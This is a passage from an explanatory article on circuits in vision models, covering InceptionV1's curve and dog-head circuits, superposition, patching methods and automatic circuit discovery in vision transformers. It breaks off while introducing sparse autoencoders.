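# Explaining and debugging vision models through their circuits, and what this offers for larger AI systems

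## What a circuit in a vision model is

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable piece of the network's work. It consists of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents (such as a curve or a car wheel), and the weighted connections between them. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

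Much of the early work studied a single image classifier, InceptionV1. It has around 10,000 neurons, which is few enough for a group of people to go through one by one, according to Distill, the online journal that hosted the project.

### From pixels to a class

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. The classifier's neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

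output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. ImageNet, the standard collection for this task, has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them over many passes through the photographs so that the correct label scores higher. Because no one sets the weights by hand, the engineers know the architecture and the data, but not what any particular neuron responds to.

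InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a neuron covers only a small window of the previous layer, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron here, also called a channel, is one detector applied across the whole image. Its output is a map of where its pattern occurs. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for example, with one weight for each relative position. The earlier neuron's activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

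These grids can be surprisingly easy to read. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the essay that set out the circuits programme, describes a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1. The detector responds to window features at the top of its grid and wheel features at the bottom. To someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect, the weights look like a rough drawing of a car.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

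Many newer vision models don't use convolutions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the "Base" version) and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image but gathers information layer by layer, and the network classifies the image using only the token's final state.

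Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token in the sequence, then brings in a mix of their contents in those proportions. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. The second stage is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The Base model has 86 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads.

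Neither stage overwrites its input. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, so that for each token

final state = starting vector + everything the heads added + everything the MLPs added

Each component of a vision transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream (leaving aside some rescaling). A head's contribution stays in the sum until something cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a component in layer 11 directly, and the connections worth tracing are no longer only those between neighbouring layers. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so there is little reason to expect the 300th coordinate of the stream to mean anything by itself. A vision transformer also has to learn nearly all spatial relations from scratch, where a convolutional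 network has neighbourhoods built in, so its connections offer no ready-made picture like the one of the car.

CLIP is a family of models that match images with text. Each model has an image encoder, which can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector in a shared space. Developers often use the image encoder to process pictures in a larger system. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs, over a billion per batch, did not.

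To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the captions, and picks the one whose vector is closest in angle to the image's vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Users can change the classes by writing new captions. Unlike a standard classifier, CLIP has no fixed "dog" output with its own weights, so explaining why it chose "dog" has to start from the match between the image's vector and the caption's vector.

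### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues based their research programme on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can rigorously study and understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those held up, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

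"Direction" has a precise meaning here. The state of a layer with n neurons on a given image is a list of n activations, a₁ to aₙ. A direction assigns a coefficient to each neuron, and the strength of the feature is the weighted sum

f = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ.

If all the coefficients but one are zero, the feature is a single neuron. It is harder to say which directions count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked with one they admitted was slightly circular, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two requirements that are easier to test. The activation has to predict the presence of the concept, and changing the activation has to change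 the model's behaviour accordingly. The second requirement matters more for debugging, because changing a feature that merely accompanies a mistake won't fix it.

The meaning of "circuit" has also changed a little. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them, often with fewer than a dozen features. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), which studies vision transformers, defines it as a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs. The set should be faithful, meaning that the model does its task nearly as well as before when only those connections carry the image's real signal. Measuring this shows whether the parts suffice, but somebody still has to work out what each part does, whereas every node in the older kind of circuit already has a meaning.

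Many neurons respond to several different things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they make circuits harder to understand. For example, neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly excite this neuron to check whether it was responding to some shared feature, such as a car's headlights and grille looking like a face. The images contained whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each as a separate thing.

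This makes circuits harder to analyze because the possible meanings of each connection multiply. Suppose one neuron responds to five unrelated things and connects to a neuron in the next layer that responds to five others. That connection carries 5 × 5 = 25 possible links between something the first neuron detects and something the second detects. Perhaps training strengthened the connection because car fronts are evidence for trucks, and the link from cat legs to whatever else the second neuron detects is a side effect that other neurons cancel. All 25 links share the same weight, so nobody can tell from the weight which ones the network uses, or cut one link without cutting the other 24.

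The car detector suggests why training would produce such neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron dedicated to cars in layer 4c, but the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph.

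This can work because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

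The drawback is interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also registers on each of its neighbours with a strength of cos 72°, about 0.31, even if they are absent. The network can filter out a signal that weak with a threshold. But if the two features on either side of an absent one are active together, the absent feature reads 0.62, while the two active ones read only 0.19 each because they partly cancel. The scheme is worthwhile only if such coincidences are rare.

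Researchers don't yet know how closely real networks follow the toy model. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have more neurons than they need. For vision, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks. This is one reason researchers now look for features mostly with sparse autoencoders and less often neuron by neuron. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activity through a large dictionary of features.

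The other claims of 2020 have mixed support. Barez and colleagues regard the claim that features are directions as a useful approximation that fails in some cases. Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly curve detectors and a few other simple features that appeared in several convolutional networks. They thought the programme could continue without universality but would take far more work, since every important model would need its own investigation.

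### Heatmaps and circuits

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the answer. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes several ways to make one. Grad-CAM combines a layer's activation maps with gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if those activations changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the score backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. These methods usually produce a number for each place in the image.

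A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) compares a conventional heatmap of this error with the output of its own method, which splits the network's internal activity into recurring concepts and estimates how much each one influenced the label. The heatmap highlighted parts of the picture but did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and what looked like ski pants, which people tend to wear when they shovel snow from a driveway. The network's training images probably included no spacesuits.

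That is a much better explanation, but it is not yet a circuit. It identifies what the network represented at the astronaut's legs and how much that mattered. A circuit would also show how earlier features combine into the "ski pants" feature and which connections carry it to the shovel score. One could then work out what else would activate the feature.

Heatmaps can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some maps barely depend on the model's weights, even though they are supposed to explain the model. They still recommend heatmaps for triage and first audits, where speed matters. Circuits take far more computing and researcher time to find, so they need to provide something that a heatmap cannot.

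### What a debugging tool has to deliver

Suppose a classifier has learned to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car because many freight cars in its training photographs had graffiti on them. It labels a wall covered in graffiti "freight car", and an engineer wants to know whether a circuit can help.

The circuit should locate the cause of the error. If the model labels a photograph of graffiti as a freight car, the engineer needs to know that a graffiti feature feeds into the freight-car score and that removing this connection eliminates the wrong answer. Finding the feature active on the photograph is not enough, since it should be active on a picture of graffiti.

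A circuit explanation should also predict failures that nobody has seen yet. If it is right, the model may misclassify a painted bus or bridge too, and may score a freshly washed freight car too low. An explanation that fits only the photograph that prompted the search could have been made up after the fact. Olah and colleagues applied this standard from the start, holding that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change.

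A circuit should also support a repair that leaves the rest of the model intact. Polysemantic neurons make this especially difficult. If the neuron that represents graffiti also represents patterned fabric, switching it off corrects the model's errors on freight cars but makes it worse at recognising quilts. Żukowska and colleagues therefore treat targeted correction as a separate test of a circuit, in addition to whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

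A circuit can pass the first of these tests and fail the last. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. One reason is that when an engineer switches off one component, others may take over its work. After an edit, the engineer has to test the model again on the painted walls and the quilts.

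## Reading an algorithm from the weights by hand

To reverse engineer a network by hand, a researcher first works out what the neurons respond to, then reads the weights that connect them. Without the first step, the weights mean very little. If one neuron is known to detect dog heads and another to detect a dog's head and neck together, the grid of 25 weights between them shows which side of the neck the head has to be on. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a label such as "dog head" to a variable name in a computer program, and the weights to the program's instructions.

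The most thorough attempt covers ten neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them partly to persuade people who doubted that neurons have understandable meanings. Most researchers agree that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels for someone to follow every connection back to the image.

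### How the curve detectors work

The ten neurons are in layer 3b, the fifth layer of the network, and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. A circle of that size would span about half the width of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation of curve, such as an arch, an upside-down arch or something in between, and less as the curve turns away from it. The ten orientations are spread around the full 360 degrees.

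The 3b curve detectors get their main inputs from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. Each connection is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. In the grid from an early curve detector to a 3b detector of the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The 3b neuron therefore adds up the evidence for small pieces of curve along the path of the larger curve. In the grid from an early detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

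A small example shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, but their signs follow the pattern in the network. The neuron is an arch detector, and it receives one map from an early arch detector and another from an early cup detector:

```
From the early arch detector     From the early cup detector

  0   1   1   1   0                0  -1  -1  -1   0
  1   0   0   0   1               -1   0   0   0  -1
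  0   0   0   0   0                0   0   0   0   0
  0   0   0   0   0                0   0   0   0   0
  0   0   0   0   0                0   0   0   0   0
```

The neuron's constant is −2, so its weighted inputs must add up to more than 2 before it outputs anything. If the image contains an arch that follows the positive weights, the early arch detector outputs 1 at the three positions along the top and 0.5 at the two ends, where the curve has begun to tilt. If it contains a cup whose lowest part runs along the top row, with the rest above the grid, the early cup detector outputs 1 at three positions. A bold straight line along the top row partly matches both early detectors, and each outputs 0.8 there.

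| Image | Early arch detector adds | Early cup detector adds | Constant | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cup | 0 | −3 × 1 = −3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Straight line | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | −3 × 0.8 = −2.4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The negative weights stop the arch detector from firing for a straight line, which would total 0.4 without them. If the arch moves down by two rows, its activity falls on zeros and the output at the original position is 0. The network applies the same grids at every position, so the neuron fires two rows further down instead.

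The real weights have more structure than this. An early detector tilted slightly clockwise from the arch has larger positive weights on the right-hand side, which is where an arch itself tilts clockwise. When two 3b detectors are 90 degrees apart, the patterns of weights in their grids are also 90 degrees apart. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. It saves a great deal of work, because understanding one member of such a family more or less means understanding the others. The same team trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible, but it developed its own curve detectors, along with counterparts to several other rotated families in InceptionV1.

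The readable 5 by 5 grids are slightly idealised. InceptionV1 computes these connections in two stages. It first combines the channels into a smaller number, then applies a cut-off at zero before applying the spatial weights. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two stages together, and acknowledge that this ignores the cut-off.

### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

A plausible explanation of the weights can still be wrong, so *Zoom In* gives seven separate arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors. None of the arguments is specific to curves, and the paper recommends them as a general toolkit.

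| Argument | What the researchers did | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Started from noise and adjusted the pixels to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible | Other things that excite the neuron weakly |
| Dataset examples | Looked at the ImageNet photographs for which the neuron fires | Whether the curve causes the firing or only accompanies the cause |
| Synthetic images | Drew curves with chosen orientations, radii and colours | Kinds of image that nobody drew |
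| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that excite one neuron and recorded the whole family | Changes other than rotation |
| Implementation | Read the weights into the neuron | The many small weights |
| Use | Read the weights from the neuron to the next layer | How far the final label depends on curves |
| Handwritten weights | Wrote a new set of weights from the supposed algorithm and compared the responses | Whatever else the original neurons do |

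Feature visualisation, synthetic images and joint tuning are causal tests, because researchers change the image and observe the neuron, whereas dataset examples show only correlations. Of the neurons in the family, *Curve Detectors* examines neuron 379 most closely. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone relying on photographs alone might have called it a clock detector. Synthetic images rule this out, because a simple drawn curve without a clock can push the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on ImageNet. Colour and brightness make little difference. A sharp angle excites the neuron less than a curve does, and rounding off the corner increases the response.

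Feature visualisation also gives some evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to a second feature. The images show curves even when the procedure rewards them for differing from one another. A neuron with two equally strong triggers would probably produce images of both, as the one for cat faces and car fronts did. But this test finds what activates a neuron most strongly, and neuron 379 fires in about 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly and rarely near its maximum.

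To find out what causes the weaker responses, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve in an opposing direction. Strong activations went almost entirely with curves. Weak activations were much more mixed, and because they are so common the team needed some way to decide how much they matter. It weighted each activation by its size:

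contribution = activation × how often that activation occurs

By this measure, an activation of 1 at 1,000 positions counts as much as an activation of 100 at 10 positions. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

That leaves 45% for images that the labeller did not count as the right kind of curve. *Curve Detectors* attributes most of this to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and there is some evidence for that. Cammarata found faint curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of them, because of afterimages. When the team drew a picture of the inputs that had excited the neuron, many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain subtle curves. This check is weaker than it looks, because the picture is built from the previous layer's features. The neuron's strongest inputs are themselves curve and line detectors, so the picture may contain curves almost regardless of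 the photograph. If neuron 379 has a second trigger, it is probably in that 45%. Olah and colleagues conclude only that any other trigger must be rare or weak.

The small weights leave a similar gap. The large weights show a curve-detection algorithm and no sign of a competing one, but each neuron also has many smaller connections whose role nobody worked out. In the worked example, if 200 of these connections each contributed 0.01, they would add 2 to the total, as much as the arch detector's whole output for an arch. They may well cancel out in practice, and the synthetic images suggest that they mostly do for plain curves, but an unusual photograph could still make them add up.

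Tiny changes in a drawn curve's angle or radius, barely visible to a person, can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron's general behaviour well but is a poor guide to its exact output on a given image. The family also has gaps, orientations at which none of the ten neurons responds strongly. *Curve Detectors* attributes these partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two directions at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps, which suggests that examining neurons one at a time had missed part of the family.

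### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers have also found features in InceptionV1 that nobody had predicted, which counters the reasonable suspicion that they find only features they already have in mind, such as curves, an obvious thing to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that fire when one side of their window has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurry. A typical trigger is an object in focus against an out-of-focus background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, but the neurons also fire at the text of a watermark or where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

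To understand how the network builds these neurons, the researchers split the incoming weights into two parts, one recording which earlier neurons contribute and the other where in the window they do so. They did this with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of breaking a large table of numbers into a few components. For every detector, it produced the same two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The detectors differ mainly in how these groups are arranged. One has fine texture on the left and coarse on the right, another has the reverse, and others have them at different angles. At least one input, a texture-contrast neuron, doesn't fit this scheme neatly. It already has a spatial pattern of its own but seems to serve as just another fine-texture detector.

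The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the family, eight help detect boundaries. Their weights are similar whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense because either arrangement can mark where an object ends. The researchers found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This supports universality better than a resemblance between single neurons would, because the researchers recovered the same two ingredients in the networks whose weights they factorised.

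### Dog heads and cars

Recognising a beagle takes more than detecting textures and curves. ImageNet includes roughly a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for detecting them. One of its four-layer circuits recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The circuit has a pathway for heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. At each step the two inhibit each other, and the last layer combines them. In a simplified form, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

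left pathway = max(0, L − R)

right pathway = max(0, R − L)

combined output = left pathway + right pathway

A dog that clearly faces left, with L = 3 and R = 1, gives an output of 2, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts with no consistent direction, with L = 3 and R = 3, gives 0. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this solution rather than a cruder one in which any collection of dog parts counts as a head.

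The weights also encode how the parts should be arranged. The neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Where the pathways join, the regions of positive weights extend in different directions from the centre, so left-facing and right-facing dogs both produce a response with the snout in the same place. This circuit is an important route to the later head detectors, but more direct routes from dog parts also exist.

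In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the model to misclassify animals facing right, the specific kind of mistake one would predict from the circuit. This goes further than the arguments about curves. Most of those concern what makes a neuron fire, and none includes a measurement of the neuron's effect on the final label. For debugging, one would also want to know whether the model still classified left-facing animals correctly after the edit.

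The car detector is simpler. Its window weights are above its wheel weights, so we can predict that a photograph of an overturned car will excite the neuron less than one of an upright car, even though every part is still visible.

The car signal is harder to trace past the car detector because the next layer holds it in superposition with dog features. Tracing it means following several connections, each of which also carries information about dogs. The weights into the car detector are among the easiest in the network to read, but they cover only about half the path from the image to the label.

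### Rebuilding the curve circuit

Building something is a stricter test of understanding than describing it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used the main ideas of the algorithm that the team had read from InceptionV1 to build an artificial version from scratch. Instead of copying the trained weights, the researchers wrote a short Python program that set all the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up from edges and lines to curves. This is practical because the circuit is symmetric, so a program can take one template and rotate it.

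The team then showed both versions drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the handwritten neurons' responses approximated those of the originals. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found the core of the algorithm. If they had misread the role of the early curve detectors, for example, their handwritten network would probably not have responded to the right curves at the right angles.

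However, the test covers only part of the neurons' behaviour. It uses drawn curves that vary in radius and angle, which are what the handwritten version was designed for, while the original neurons also have to handle fur, shadows and cluttered backgrounds. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, reports that the researchers put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. I wouldn't treat "mostly" as a measurement, because the list gives no figure and its author specialises in language models. The list also includes, as open problems, how much performance a handwritten version can recover and whether someone could add colour.

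The list also proposes a harder test called causal scrubbing. The researcher replaces activity inside the network with activity from other images wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is incomplete. This would test the small weights directly, whereas the handwritten version omits whatever the researchers did not understand. The test is difficult to do with photographs because it needs images that differ in one controlled respect and match in the others.

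### What hand analysis explains, and what it costs

An account of this kind explains a component such as a curve detector very well, including what it responds to, how the network computes the response, and which later neurons use it. It also supports predictions about images and edits nobody has tried. But it explains much less about why a photograph received the wrong label. An engineer investigating the graffiti and freight cars from the previous section would get little help from the curve detectors, although they surely respond to the lettering. The useful part of the network would be much nearer the output, where hand analysis is most difficult.

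Neurons in layer 4a are also harder to name with confidence. One first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other orientations. Photographs showed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. *Curve Detectors* describes the choice between "curve" and "cup" at this depth as partly a judgement call.

The work is slow. The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons and spent months. They argue that this exaggerates the effort required, since they understood the basics of the family at first glance from a feature visualisation and a few photographs, and spent the rest of the time on details and on developing methods that others can reuse. That seems fair for a rough catalogue, but it is less reassuring for an audit, which would need to find rare second triggers and small unexplained weights.

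In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in early vision. Early vision covers the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, so about 845 of the understood neurons are there. The other 2,155 or so make up about 24% of the nearly 9,000 neurons in later layers.

Explaining the remaining 7,000 neurons as thoroughly as the curve detectors would take one person 175 years if each group of ten took three months. Quicker methods could make the true figure far lower, but the later layers offer fewer shortcuts. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah wrote that symmetry can simplify early vision by as much as 50 times. In the middle layers, families of rotated neurons become less common and mirror-image pairs take their place, so understanding one neuron often explains only one other.

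The same call for proposals estimated that about 30% of InceptionV1 had been reverse engineered and said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. The curve circuit, with around 50,000 parameters, was the largest anyone had worked out by hand, and it was many orders of magnitude smaller than the language models of the time.

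## Extracting circuits automatically

Finding circuits by hand is slow, so researchers now leave most of the search to programs. Some programs work with the model's existing parts, such as neurons and attention heads, and remove the connections that a given behaviour doesn't need. Others first train a second network to translate the model's activations into features with clearer meanings, then trace the connections between those features. Both approaches rely on changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

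### Ablation and patching

Ablation means switching off a component by overwriting its output. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero can be far from the values the rest of the network normally receives. Suppose a neuron outputs between 8 and 10 on every photograph. Later layers were trained with values of about 9, so setting the neuron to zero may make the network's answer wrong even if the variation between 8 and 10 carries no useful information. Researchers therefore often use the neuron's mean or median over many images.

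In activation patching, the replacement output comes from a second image that differs from the first in one respect. A researcher runs the model on a clean image, such as a graffiti-covered freight car in a railway yard, and on a corrupted image, such as the same yard without the car. The researcher then reruns the model on the clean image, but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the freight-car score falls, the component's original output carried information about the car that the score depends on.

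Researchers can also patch a single connection. Because of the residual stream, the input to a transformer component is a sum of contributions from earlier components. They can therefore swap an earlier component's contribution to the input of one later component, and leave it unchanged for every other later component.

Take an invented network with three components. A responds to wheels, B responds to graffiti, and C combines them:

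```
C     = max(0, A + B − 3)
score = 2 × C + 0.5 × A
```

On the clean image A = 2 and B = 3, so C = 2 and the freight-car score is 5. On the corrupted image all three components output 0, and the score is 0 too. There are four connections to test:

| Connection that carries its corrupted value | C | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| A → C | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B → C | 0 | 1 | 4 |
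| A → score | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C → score | 2, but the score receives 0 | 1 | 4 |

Patching A everywhere would lower the score from 5 to zero. Patching its connections one at a time shows that most of this effect passes through C. The four drops add up to 13, so they are not shares of the score. Their total exceeds the score because C goes to zero if either wheels or graffiti is missing.

Each row of the table takes a separate run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of connections. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe a faster alternative called attribution patching. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes, to estimate all the drops at once:

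estimated drop = gradient × (clean value − corrupted value)

This takes one run on each image and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. For A → C it gives 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct. For B → C it gives 2 × 3 = 6, but the real drop is 4, because C reaches zero once B falls to 1.

### Pruning the model's own connections

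*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes the forerunner in vision, a program for convolutional networks. The program scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the first neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the second. It picks the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting neurons by how strongly they link to those already picked, until the selection stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, it recovered every neuron in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1, along with several others that respond to cars.

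Olah and colleagues had looked for large weights, whereas this program also takes into account which neurons are active on the images. To compare the two approaches, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, with a separate class for each of 20 pairs. They then blocked the circuit for one object by zeroing its neurons in one layer and letting the change reach only the circuit's neurons in the next. This had a negligible effect on accuracy when they chose the neurons by weight, but when they used their own scores, the model became much worse at the classes containing that object. After they blocked the sports-car circuit, the model still recognized the loafer but not the car in a picture of both, giving roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer.

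This program keeps or drops whole neurons, and it always keeps the same number in each layer. For language models, researchers had already begun to prune individual connections. *Towards automated circuit discovery for mechanistic interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) tested an algorithm called ACDC on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like the Base vision transformer. For a task that involves comparing numbers, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

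Żukowska and colleagues adapted this approach to vision transformers as Vi-CD (visual circuit discovery). They reduced the number of connections by giving all the heads in a layer a shared input. Each head still sends its output separately, but the input is shared, so a circuit shows what reaches a layer's attention and not which head uses it. This leaves 2,041 possible connections in the Base model, including those from the image and to the final scores.

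Images are harder to corrupt than sentences. A researcher can corrupt a sentence by changing one word, but an object in a photograph covers many patches, and blanking them out would produce a picture unlike anything the model saw in training. Żukowska and colleagues used the dataset ForAug, whose makers cut the labelled object out of ImageNet photographs and filled the hole with plausible background. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly, together with the versions without the object.

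Vi-CD can then run the model with any chosen set of connections intact. Let r_u be what component u adds to the residual stream, and let i(u → v) be 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The input to v is

in_v = Σ_u [ i(u → v) × r_u(clean) + (1 − i(u → v)) × r_u(corrupted) ]

The search starts with every connection intact and goes through them one by one:

1. Give one connection its corrupted value and run the model.
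2. If the target class's score falls by less than a set threshold, leave the corrupted value in place for good. Otherwise, restore the clean value.
3. Go to the next connection, and test it in the network as pruned so far.

With a threshold of 2, this procedure would remove only A → score from the invented network, leaving a circuit of three connections with a score of 4. Real thresholds are much smaller. Żukowska and colleagues set one for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of the model's performance, and the thresholds they list for ViT-Base range from about 0.016 to 0.072.

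The order of testing can affect the result. If two connections carry the same information, removing either one alone does little harm. The search discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so a connection's absence from the circuit doesn't prove that the model never uses it.

On ViT-Base, circuits with about 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total, classified images of the target class almost perfectly. They had about a tenth as many connections as comparably accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the strongest competing method. EAP is attribution patching applied to connections, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, so that one unrepresentative gradient matters less. Plain EAP did little better than removing connections at random.

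Vi-CD needs a lot of computing time because it has to patch every connection at least once. With 2,041 connections and 128 photographs, this requires over 260,000 passes through the model for a single class.

The accuracy figures also come only from images of the target class, so a circuit that raised the zebra score for every image would still classify every zebra correctly. A further experiment makes it less likely that the circuits work this way. Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for pairs of classes in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without extra training. However, they used ten classes that look quite different, such as churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and two similar breeds of dog would be harder to tell apart.

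The search can miss part of a circuit if the corrupted image shares features with the original. Suppose a model recognises koalas partly by the eucalyptus leaves behind them, and the leaves appear in both images. A connection that carries "eucalyptus" then has nearly the same value in both, so swapping the values changes almost nothing and the search removes the connection. The circuit that remains looks sufficient, but the pruned model still receives the eucalyptus signal through the corrupted value, and the background continues to support the answer.

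Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want circuits for recognising objects, but it is a serious limitation for an engineer looking for shortcuts, since the method misses some of them. It can still find others. For example, graffiti on the side of a freight car disappears along with the car, so a connection that carries information about the graffiti can survive the pruning. Other pairs of images reveal other circuits. To study misleading text, Żukowska and colleagues compared photographs with and without added words.

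### Replacing neurons with learned features

A pruned circuit may contain a connection from the third head in layer 7 to the MLP in layer 9 without any indication of what passes along it. Both components probably handle many kinds of information. Sparse autoencoders help by giving the circuit smaller parts that are easier to name. A common version, the TopK autoencoder, works like this:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

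x̂ = W_dec z + b

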